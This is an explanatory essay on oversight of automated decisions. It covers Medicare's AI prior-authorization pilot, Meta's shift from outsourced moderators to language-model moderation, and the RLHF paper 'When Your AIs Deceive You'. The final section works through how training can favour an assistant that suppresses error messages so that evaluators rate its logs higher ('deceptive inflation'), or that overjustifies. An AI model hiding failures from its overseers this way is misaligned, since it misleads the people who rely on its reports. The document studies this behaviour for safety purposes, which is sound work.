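At an audit rate of 18 per cent, the contractor neither gains nor loses from a wrong denial. That is enough to stop it from denying requests it knows to be good, but an honest contractor with faulty software would still have no financial reason to fix it. If preventing each wrong denial costs 40 in extra clinicians' time, the expected penalty has to reach 130, which requires an audit rate of 26 per cent.

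Auditing 18 per cent of 20,000 denials means reviewing 3,600 files. CMS could review fewer files by estimating the error rate from a random sample and charging for all the errors that rate implies. If auditors drew 400 of the 20,000 denials at random and found 40 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 13 per cent. A charge of 90 for each of the estimated 2,000 wrong denials would remove the gain, although CMS had read only 2 per cent of the files. The contractor would no doubt dispute the charge for the 1,960 estimated errors in files that nobody had reviewed.

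The penalty seems to be weaker than any of this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records in March 2026 and found among them a guide under which low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. Suppose a contractor earns 100,000 from 1,000 correct denials, then makes 200 wrong ones and keeps the payment for 180 of them. It now earns 118,000. A 10 per cent cut leaves it with 106,200, which is more than it would have earned without the wrong denials. If the cut applies, the contractor loses money overall when it makes fewer than about 124 wrong denials and profits when it makes more, with each additional one adding 81 on average.

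That calculation leaves out CMS's power to withhold payments or end an agreement, which could cost a contractor years of income. These threats probably account for most of the deterrence, but CMS can carry them out only if it knows that a contractor is inaccurate.

An auditor can tell whether a denial follows Medicare's criteria, given the documents in the file. If the doctor's office forgot to attach a note about earlier treatment, the auditor may correctly mark the denial as accurate even though the patient qualified. CMS's contractors could therefore earn excellent audit scores while denying many patients treatment they need, just as the water official could approve every order correctly based on an inaccurate valve map.

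### Over 20,000 denials in three months

In September, EFF released about 1,000 pages obtained through its lawsuit and reported that two contractors had denied more than 20,000 requests in the programme's first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. EFF opposes the programme's incentives and is a party to the case, but according to its list of the documents, the status reports come from the regional claims processors. Any bias is therefore more likely to be in EFF's choice of pages than in the counts.

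Denial counts show where an auditor should start, but they don't measure the error rate. CMS chose these services because it believed many of the claims were improper, and if half the requests in Washington broke the rules, denying that half would be right.

The Texas figures are more informative because they show what happened when physicians reviewed the requests that were not approved at first. The Medicare Policy Initiative, citing The Washington Post, reports that the approval rate was about 62 per cent initially and 84 per cent after this review. The physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests they reviewed, or 58 per cent. This suggests that physician review in Texas is more than a formality, which is reassuring because EFF cites research that AI recommendations often influence the people who check them. It also suggests that the initial review delayed many requests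 that met the rules. The final rate is still below the 90 per cent or more that is common in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare. The Initiative warns that the figures cover a short period in one state.

If CMS published how often clinicians at each of the six contractors overrule the software, it would be easier to tell which clinicians were checking it and which were mostly agreeing with it. Clinicians who almost never overrule the software may have excellent software or may not be reading the files, and an audit of a few hundred cases could show which.

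### CMS's letters to four contractors

In October, EFF published over 800 more pages of records (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). They include letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) summarises the letters and the companies' replies.

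| Contractor | What CMS complained of | Written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said clinical reviews were unaffected |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
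| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the release |

CMS ordered Innovaccer to produce a correction plan and threatened to withhold its pay. It also demanded a plan from Virtix, which had broken the programme's 72-hour limit on decisions, according to Healthcare Dive. CMS acted quickly, given how new the programme was. It heard about Virtix partly through complaints from doctors, who had a strong reason to complain and could write to the agency directly, whereas the tenant in the water example could reach only the contractor.

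Most of the faults were in letters, portals and complaint handling, which bring in no money by themselves. The 1991 result predicts neglect of such work, but the rushed start explains the faults at least as well. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, saying that "auto-affirming is the only path available". A company concerned only with its income from denials would be unlikely to approve everything.

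Of the complaints in the table, only the one about Virtix's denial patterns concerns the decisions themselves. As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that anybody lost necessary care, and they do not record what happened to any patient. CMS had caught contractors failing to send decisions, which an agency can check with a list of dates, but checking whether a decision was right takes much more.

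### Three days or three weeks

CMS told members of Congress that early reports showed contractors deciding within one to three days. The University of Washington's medical system, quoted in the Cantwell report, reported an average wait of 15 to 20 days in April and had almost 100 patients waiting for spinal injections.

Both figures could be correct. In a letter to CMS, 31 House Democrats suggested that the agency measures the time only until the contractor decides (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). The doctor also needs a tracking number to submit the claim, which may arrive much later. Genzeon's 459 unsent letters fit this explanation. CMS also warned in its published answers that requests sent through the regional claims processors could take longer than 72 hours, so the route may account for some of the difference. For a patient in pain, the useful measure is the time until the doctor can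 go ahead, which can get longer even while the contractor meets its target.

The Cantwell report also includes a Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals, in which procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks. The text describes the four to eight weeks as the wait for approval, but the table describes it as the time to complete the procedure, so the total wait is unclear. The hospitals lose income when a contractor denies or delays treatment, and 16 hospitals in one state cannot represent the whole programme. Still, CMS's own letters also indicate delays, as does a status report in EFF's records that mentions a request unanswered after 83 days.

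### Who went without treatment

The broadest evidence so far comes from Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared electronic health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country, without using the contractors' or CMS's files. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that spinal steroid injections fell 15 per cent relative to the trend elsewhere in the first six months, and the other targeted services about 20 per cent. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no decline, so prior authorization probably caused the drops.

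The effect on injections shrank from about 21 per cent in the first quarter to 9 per cent in the second. Barnett thought doctors might be adapting to the new system. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), he questioned whether the extra work would be justified if it changed little about who gets care. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, funded the research.

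Neprash said the study could not yet answer whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Levin-Scherz (2026) calls it low value in the headline of his summary, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, although he acknowledges this uncertainty and says some patients might benefit from these services. A fall of 15 per cent would look the same in these data whether or not the injections doctors stopped giving were useful.

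Some of the drop may also come from doctors who never sent a request. A doctor who expects an argument may prescribe painkillers instead, which leaves no denial, appeal or file for an auditor to review. The contractor earns nothing in these cases, so its incentives don't explain them. Even perfect audits of every decision would miss these patients, and only a comparison of whole populations, like Neprash and Barnett's, can detect them.

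CMS can take that comparison further. The contractors hold the requests, the AI output and the clinicians' notes, and they have to report approvals, denials, resubmissions and reversals to the agency. CMS also has Medicare's claims, so it could check whether a patient who was denied in February had back surgery in June. To measure the effect on patients, it could compare those in the pilot states with similar patients elsewhere. Comparing denied patients with approved ones would mislead, because the two groups differ from the start. The cross-state approach is practical, since an evaluation of Medicare's earlier prior authorization for repeated ambulance trips used it and found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

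Claims data would still miss much of what doctors complain about. Edgerly's weeks at home, for example, produced no hospital bill. CMS planned to survey patients and doctors about the ease, speed and clarity of the process, but measuring pain would require another question. CMS also requires contractors to cooperate with an independent evaluation that includes effects on the quality of care.

### What Congress asked, and what it may decide

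In their June 2026 letter, House Democrats asked CMS for each state's denial, appeal and reversal rates, the share of denied requests that Medicare eventually paid for, the time doctors waited for decisions, and the release date of its first audit. Answers would greatly improve the public record, which at the time contained no comprehensive data from CMS. But the House Democrats did not ask what happened to the health of patients whose requests were denied.

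Under GAO's finding, the pilot was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress, so opponents could force a vote on repeal. On 16 July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up the resolution, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would ban funding for the pilot, but it stalled.

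WISeR is still running under a stopgap spending law that expires on 11 December 2026. Hanson noted that the next spending bill could include a ban, and that Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. A House Democratic task force has already recommended ending the programme. If it survives, CMS may add companies, regions and services. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF discusses services that need urgent decisions, such as air ambulances and cancer treatment. CMS had limited the first list to treatments it thought patients could safely wait for. A doctor can resubmit a request for a back injection several times, and the patient may still benefit when it is approved. If a contractor refused an air ambulance, a reversal three weeks later would take away the contractor's payment but would not help the patient.

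## What does a platform learn from outsourced content moderation?

CMS can look for the effects of a denial in Medicare's later bills. Social media companies have no such record. If they remove a post that would have helped somebody, or leave up one that gets somebody hurt, they usually cannot see the consequences. They do have a great deal of data on whether their reviewers agree with each other.

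For years, most of those reviewers worked for other companies. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, put the number of people moderating Facebook and Instagram at 15,000, the great majority of them employed by outside vendors. Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) wrote the rules and was responsible for the results, so it was the overseer and the vendors were its intermediaries. In 2026 Meta began replacing much of this arrangement with AI.

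### A photograph from Tunis

Suppose a nurse in Tunis photographs a man badly hurt at a protest and posts the picture with the name of the hospital so his family can find him. Facebook's software flags it as graphic violence and sends it to a vendor's office in another country. Christopher Gray, who moderated for the vendor CPL in Dublin from 2017, told Barrett he was supposed to spend 30 to 60 seconds on each item, though Facebook says its vendors do not enforce quotas. Gray could click "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing", which covers a picture with a warning. The moderator who gets the nurse's post doesn't read Arabic, and the translation software garbles the caption. He clicks "delete" when the right choice was "disturbing".

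The decision may then come up in a quality audit. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes these audits at a Phoenix site run by the vendor Cognizant. Facebook randomly picked 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions a moderator made each week. Another Cognizant employee, paid a dollar an hour more, judged them, and Facebook staff checked some of those judgements. If the auditor reads the same garbled caption and also chooses "delete", the moderator's decision counts as accurate.

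The nurse can appeal. If the next reviewer reads Arabic, the picture may go back up, perhaps after the family has spent two days phoning hospitals. Facebook then learns that the picture did not break its rules, but not whether the family found him. If she never appeals, Facebook's records count the removal as correct.

### What the accuracy score counted

Facebook told its vendors to put accuracy above everything else, and it defined accuracy as agreement with the audit. "This number is fake," said a moderator whom Newton calls Miguel, pointing out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision counted as correct.

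The audit score is still useful. The audit drew its cases at random, which makes it a better sample than complaints, and agreement shows whether thousands of people are applying the same rules in the same way. But the score does not reveal mistakes that moderators and auditors share, and people who work from the same training slides and translation software will share many of them. Moderators also lost points for some differences that no user would notice, such as picking the wrong reason from the menu when they rightly deleted a post.

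At the time of Newton's report the target was 95 per cent, and Cognizant usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. A year later, Barrett gave 98 per cent as the general goal for moderation sites. Moderators who fell below the target could lose their jobs, and with so few decisions audited, their scores depended heavily on luck. If Facebook sampled 55 decisions a week, a moderator who agreed with the auditors 97 per cent of the time would still score below 95 per cent in more than one week in five.

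Moderators therefore had good reason to dispute every mark against them, which they called "getting the point back". Clifford Jeudy, who worked at Cognizant's site in Tampa, estimated that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned. On 100 audited decisions with 10 errors, that would raise a score from 90 to almost 97 per cent without any change in how he reviewed posts. Some of these disputes must have corrected real mistakes by auditors. Others were about facts that neither the moderator nor the auditor could establish. Gray, for example, deleted a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest because he took it to show a violent death. The auditor thought the evidence of death was insufficient and marked Gray wrong, and the picture went back up.

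When moderators are scored this way, their safest decision is the one the auditor will make. That was often hard to guess because Facebook issued new guidance almost daily. After the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers told moderators to remove a video and a few hours later told them to leave it up. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes after reading an outdated instruction at the top of their feed.

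The arrangement also kept Facebook from hearing about gaps in its rules. Every moderator Newton asked about it said that Cognizant's managers discouraged staff from taking questions to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client, so the Phoenix site made up its own rules. When Facebook's standards did not clearly cover erotic choking, a team leader decided that such pictures could stay unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Facebook received an accuracy score from Phoenix every week, but it did not receive the question. Nobody in Phoenix was paid per removal, as Medicare's contractors are per denial, but the fear of losing a job or a client was enough to keep such questions from Facebook.

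### Why appeals miss most mistakes

Appeals seem to give a platform information that doesn't depend on its auditors, because the person who appeals knows what the post meant. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5 per cent of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 1 per cent of the 9,000 whose posts broke the rules do too, the platform receives 50 justified appeals and 90 unjustified ones. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, 50 of the 140 succeed.

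The platform could report that 36 per cent of appeals succeed, which sounds terrible, or that it reversed only 0.5 per cent of its removals, which sounds excellent. Neither figure is close to the true error rate of 10 per cent.

The figures are not much better for detecting change. The table adds two cases in which appealing becomes harder and everyone appeals half as often.

| | Wrong removals | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate | Reversed, as a share of removals |
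|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,000 | 140 | 50 | 36% | 0.5% |
| Appealing gets harder | 1,000 | 70 | 25 | 36% | 0.25% |
| Appealing gets harder and errors double | 2,000 | 90 | 50 | 56% | 0.5% |

In the second row, reversals halve although the platform makes as many mistakes as before. In the third, it makes twice as many mistakes, but the share of reversals looks the same as at the start. The success rate rises in that row only because both groups gave up at the same rate. If only the wrongly treated users had given up, the success rate would have been 38 per cent and nobody would have noticed the extra mistakes.

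All this concerns posts that the platform took down. The problem of selective labels arises again with harmful posts left up, because such a post may produce no appeal. Its author has no complaint, and the people it threatens may never see it.

### Checking a random sample

Meta has a better method than counting appeals. It samples the posts it has removed, has people label them again, and calculates what share actually broke the rules. The nurse's photograph is equally likely to be sampled whether or not she appeals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same post, with a third to break ties, and acknowledges that labellers sometimes make mistakes.

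The results are close to the invented example. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that about one removal in ten was a mistake. It also states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted, but people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so even that share could amount to more than a hundred million posts. By the end of June 2026, about 91 per cent of removals on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

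For posts left up, Meta estimates *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. This estimate also depends on people's labels, which sometimes change more than the content does. In the third quarter of 2025, measured prevalence of nudity and of violent content rose on both platforms. Meta attributed the rise largely to better training and new procedures for its reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. If that explanation is right, Meta had been undercounting before and could not have detected this from the earlier figures.

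A more accurate label would still only record whether a post broke the rules. An expert who reads Arabic would restore the nurse's photograph, and Meta's figures would improve, but they would not measure how many families a removal had kept from finding someone.

### Myanmar

The best-documented case of a platform noticing harm too late comes from Myanmar. In March 2018, UN investigators concluded that Facebook had played a "determining role" in the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The army and allied Buddhist groups killed as many as 10,000 people, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. Barrett found that Facebook had almost entirely ignored anti-Rohingya propaganda for years. During the ethnic cleansing, it had at most a few moderators who spoke Burmese, all working for vendors outside the country.

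An accuracy score could not have shown this, because it covers only posts that somebody reviews. Appeals could not have either, because people whose propaganda stays up have nothing to appeal. A global prevalence figure would hardly have changed. Myanmar had 23 million of Facebook's roughly 2.5 billion users, or 0.9 per cent. If they accounted for the same share of views, and 1 per cent of views in Myanmar were of incitement, the worldwide figure would have risen by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which is about the width of the range Meta publishes for prevalence.

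Local civil society groups did warn Facebook, but at first it did not act on the warnings. "Unfortunately, it took a lot of criticism to get us to realize," Guy Rosen, its vice president for integrity, told Barrett. More Burmese speakers would probably not have stopped the army, but Facebook would have known sooner what people were using its site for. It later arranged for vendors to hire more than 100 Burmese speakers and built software to detect hate speech in Burmese. To do this, it first had to convert the country's non-standard lettering into the international format.

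### Meta replaces its vendors with AI

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on vendors and more on AI systems built on large language models. Bloomberg's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* reported that the change would take a few years and that people would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals from users who had lost their accounts.

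It has gone faster than that suggests. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that they would handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises the report and adds that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that money is the reason and cites quality instead. It told the Guardian in November that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 per cent more violations.

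Employees gave the Guardian a very different account. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one who called the change "really a mess". That employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Others described "skeleton teams", some at half their former size, and software that misses nuance, particularly outside English. They also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected, which makes the appeals figures in the table above misleading.

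An outside count seems to support them. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. But the group hears only from people who know it exists, so part of the increase may have come from more people knowing about it. Meta's own figures improved over a similar period, with the share of correct removals on Instagram rising from just over 87 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92 per cent by mid-2026. Both could be right, since Meta's figure covers pieces of content and the group counted accounts.

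### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes than whom?

Counting mistakes requires someone to decide the right answers, and Meta's public statements about the 13 per cent do not explain who did. If specialists who knew the languages labelled the test posts without seeing the AI's or the reviewers' answers, the result is good evidence that the AI applies Meta's rules better than the reviewers it replaces. If ordinary reviewers labelled the posts, the test measured how well the AI imitates them, and deleting the nurse's photograph would have counted as correct.

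This is a real possibility because, according to the Financial Times, Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Appeals decisions are probably more careful than first decisions, but they cover a narrow set of cases. In the worked example, they would supply labels for 140 of the 10,000 removals and cover only 50 of the 1,000 mistakes.

An AI that makes fewer mistakes on average can still make more in some languages. Suppose the test had 10,000 posts, 9,000 of them in English, and humans got 10 per cent wrong in every language, making 1,000 mistakes. If the AI got 8 per cent wrong in English and 15 per cent wrong in other languages, it would make 720 mistakes in English and 150 in the others, a total of 870. That is exactly 13 per cent fewer, although everyone who doesn't write in English would be worse off. These numbers are invented, but Meta has published only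 an average, which doesn't rule them out.

In March, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would also help estimate prevalence, starting with the next reports. The next enforcement report showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11 per cent of views to 0.07–0.08 per cent, and credited language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. That explanation may well be correct, but if the measuring tools changed in the same half-year, readers cannot tell how much of the fall came from the change in measurement. The models that measure prevalence may also miss the same posts as the models that remove them, if the two are similar. Meta could settle this by publishing how often its AI labels match those of human experts on the same sample.

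### Who will label the posts

The people who used to supply the labels are losing their jobs. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 people in Dublin are at risk from Meta's cuts, 720 of them at a contractor that does moderation and AI training. In February, Meta abruptly ended a major contract in Kenya, leaving more than 1,000 annotators without work.

Meta plans to have specialists take over the checking. TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* quotes the company as saying they will "design, train, oversee, and evaluate our AI systems". If about one removal in ten is wrong, a small team could estimate the global error rate to within one percentage point by labeling a random sample of 3,500 removals, which would take a week or two. Doing the same for each of 50 languages would take about 175,000 labels from people who can read those languages, and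 the labeling would have to continue because slang and politics change. In 2020, Facebook's moderators already covered only about 50 of the more than 100 languages the site supported. Using a vendor's Arabic speakers to find out what Arabic captions meant was expensive, but unless Meta hires others, nobody will be left to catch the AI's mistakes in that language.

### The case for fewer vendors

Meta has a good argument that removing the vendors will improve its view of moderation. In the earlier example, where each link in a chain passes on 70 per cent of bad results, going from three links to two raises the share that gets through from about a third to about half. The Phoenix case shows how a vendor can stop a question from reaching the client, and Barrett's interviews suggest that moderators get more help when they can ask the client directly. Valera Zaicev moderated Russian-language posts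 for CPL, at first inside Facebook's Dublin building, where he handled 60 to 80 items a day and could ask Facebook's own regional experts for help. CPL then moved him to its own premises two miles away. His target rose to 350 items, he no longer had the experts to ask, and his new supervisors "didn't know the slurs" of the region. He thought the quality of the work fell, which is plausible, though this is only one man's account.

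AI has advantages here that even a well-run vendor could not match. Meta can record every decision the software makes, test it on the same thousand posts before and after a rule change, and correct a fault everywhere at once. When a bug more than doubled wrong removals for a short time in late 2025, Meta found and reported it. The gain could be largest in the languages that vendors served worst. A model that could read Burmese reasonably well at any hour would have been far better than the handful of moderators Facebook had during the killings in Myanmar. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues list better moderation in such languages among the possible benefits in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*.

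Barrett also wanted Facebook to end outsourcing, but by hiring the moderators itself and doubling their number, so that more people who understood a place would work close to those who wrote the rules. Meta is removing both the vendors and most of the moderators, and it has cut its own staff in the same year. The employee who went looking for a team and found it disbanded had information about a fault but nobody to report it to. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a civil-society critique, argues that people in the Global South will suffer most of the harm, and what happened in Myanmar is a strong reason to take that seriously.

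### Channels outside the company

Aswad and her co-authors chair the Oversight Board, which Meta created and pays for to review a selection of its moderation decisions. The Board can question whether a rule makes sense, which an auditor in Phoenix could not. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 of its recommendations and had committed to implementing 80 per cent of them or exploring whether it could. That figure includes commitments only to explore a change, and it does not measure effects on users. Still, the Board has had some measurable influence. In its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta credits the Board with better notices to people whose posts are removed after a government complains. But the Board picks cases that raise important questions, so its cases cannot show how often Meta is wrong. For that, its chairs want Meta to publish its test results across different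 cultures and conflict zones, and to submit to independent oversight.

European users have more options under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms must give a reason for each removal, say whether software made the decision, and send both to a public database. The database holds billions of entries, which makes it useful for spotting a sudden jump in automated removals. But like the contractor's job log in the water example, it records what the platform did and why, not whether the platform was right. Meta separately reports how many removals followed complaints by users and by "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports get priority.

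The law also lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. One of these is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust and hears complaints about several large platforms. Such a body supplies a label from outside the company, and it can hear from people who reported a post that the platform left up. Its decisions do not bind the platform. Because it hears only the cases that users choose to bring, its reversal rate is no better a guide to ordinary removals than the 36 per cent in the worked example. The Centre can also find for the user by default when a platform fails to send it the post, so some of its reversals result from missing evidence.

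Another provision of the Act may be more useful for learning. It requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. This could expose a fault in Maltese or Latvian moderation that a global average would hide, though the requirement does not cover Arabic or Burmese.

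## What does an AI system learn when its evaluators see only part of the result?

Meta's moderation models learned partly from reviewers who may not have understood every caption. The same problem can arise in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Because those judgements change the system, behaviour that produces misleading reports can become more common.

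### From comparisons to training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour. The system learned Atari games and simulated robot movement from these choices, although people judged less than 1 per cent of what it did. Developers have since used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and its variants on chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict people's judgements, and then adjust the chatbot to favour answers that the reward model scores highly.

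To infer values from people's choices, researchers assume that people pick the better of two clips more often when the difference in value is larger. If one clip is worth G(s) and the other G(s′), the usual formula for the probability that a person picks the first is 1/(1 + e^(−β(G(s) − G(s′)))), where β measures how consistent the person is. With β at 1, people pick a clip worth one unit more 73 per cent of the time, and a clip worth three units more 95 per cent of the time. Given enough comparisons, a learner can infer the differences in value from these percentages. It cannot learn the absolute values, but adding the same amount to every value does not change which behaviour is best.

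This reasoning assumes that people see everything that matters to them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes *partial observability*, where an evaluator sees only some of what happened.

In Lang and colleagues' model, s is the full history of what happened, and the *return* G(s) is how good that history is by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator sees only an observation, O(s), such as a log file. From an observation o, the evaluator forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each history that could have produced it. The evaluator then rates the observation by the average return over those histories, weighted by probability and written (B·G)(o).

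Ordinary RLHF credits this rating to the history that actually occurred. The quantity that training maximises is therefore

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)),

which is the value the history appears to have. Two histories that leave the same log get the same rating, however different they were.

### An installation that fails silently

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant that installs software. It first installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for Nvidia's chips. The evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can suppress any error message by adding a short instruction to the command.

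Installing the drivers is worth 1, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r, which is 1 in the paper's main experiments. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time.

If the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a total of −5. An evaluator who thinks these are equally likely rates the log at −2, but would rate it at −4 if it showed the failure. Hiding the failure therefore raises the assistant's rating, although it lowers the true total from −4 to −5.

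| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the last row, and it did so when Lang and colleagues ran the experiment with these settings.

The evaluator here already suspects a hidden failure behind half of all silent logs. Hiding errors gets better ratings than logging them whenever that suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83 per cent when r is 1. Once the assistant has learned to hide every error, all the silent logs conceal failures, so the right level of suspicion is 100 per cent. An evaluator who knew this would rate hiding errors at its true value of 3, and logging them would again get the better rating. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that the average apparent value equals the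 true one if the evaluator knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about it, though they call these conditions unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always solve the problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the evaluator suspects that 90 per cent of silent logs come from hidden failures.

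| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The assistant ought to stop, but stopping leaves an empty log, which this evaluator distrusts. Training therefore favours an attempt that fails nine times in ten, because the evaluator rates a visible error higher than an empty log.

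Lang and colleagues name both failures and define them by the evaluator's errors. The *overestimation error* of a history is how far its apparent value exceeds its true value, and the *underestimation error* is how far it falls short, with each set to zero when it doesn't apply. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) has an average overestimation error and an average underestimation error.

Compared with some reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true value. The first table is a case of deceptive inflation and the second a case of overjustification. A behaviour counts as "deceptive" here if training has favoured it because it gives the evaluator false beliefs, whether or not there is any intent to deceive.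 The paper's everyday example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem assumes that each state of affairs always produces the same observation. Under that assumption, if RLHF would select a policy that is not truly best over one that is, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best one.

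The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals apparent value minus true value. The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the selected policy. That policy must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation. In the first table, the difference rises from 0 to 1.5, entirely from new overestimation. In the second, it rises from −5.4 to 0 because the evaluator no longer underestimates anything.

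The theorem still allows RLHF to work. If the evaluator in the first example suspected hidden failures more than 83 per cent of the time, training would select the right policy. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which the best available action looks better than it is, so a flattering appearance does not prove that a policy is bad.

Rating logs differently cannot always fix the problem, as another of the paper's examples shows. In a version about repairs, a quick repair always produces the log entry "completed", while a thorough one usually does but occasionally goes visibly wrong. If the evaluator rates "completed" above a visible fault, training favours the quick repair. If they rate it below, training favours causing a visible fault. Neither rating leads to the thorough repair, even if it is by far the best option.

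### When known beliefs are enough

Ordinary RLHF ignores that the evaluator sees only part of the result. A better learner could infer which values would have led someone with the evaluator's beliefs to give these ratings. Lang and colleagues show that several sets of values may fit the ratings, even with unlimited data. They call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*.

The CUDA example has this problem. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The true value of both successes is 11, but if the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the ratings determine only that their average is 11. Values of 111 for success with errors suppressed and −89 for success without would fit the ratings equally well, and a learner that learned those values would always suppress errors.

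A second example has no such ambiguity. The assistant installs Python, worth 1 point, and can then try to install NumPy, a mathematics package worth 5. A failed attempt loses 1 point. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. The assistant can also produce a detailed log, but this loses 1 point because the evaluator dislikes it.

Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a silent log means NumPy was installed, and rates such a log at 1.5. The ratings also show that doing nothing is worth 0, a failed attempt at NumPy without Python −1, and Python followed by a failed attempt 0. Python alone must therefore be worth 1. If installing both with a silent log is worth x in total, then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × x = 1.5. The learner can thus work out that x is 6, even though the evaluator never knowingly saw this outcome.

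This depends on knowing the 10 per cent. If the learner assumed 20 per cent, it would calculate x as 3.5 and conclude that a quiet success was worse than one with a detailed log, which is worth 5. It would then wrongly choose detailed logs. In this example, any assumed figure above 12.5 per cent leads to the same mistake. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors about beliefs produce only small errors about values, but that condition on the size of the errors can be hard to meet.

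They compared ordinary RLHF with a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account. NumPy installed successfully half the time.

| Task and evaluator | Ordinary RLHF learned to | Belief-aware version learned to | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Try CUDA and log errors | Stop | Stop |
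| NumPy, evaluator gives quiet success 90% | Stop after Python | Install NumPy quietly | Install NumPy quietly |
| NumPy, evaluator gives quiet success 10% | Produce detailed logs | Install NumPy quietly | Install NumPy quietly |

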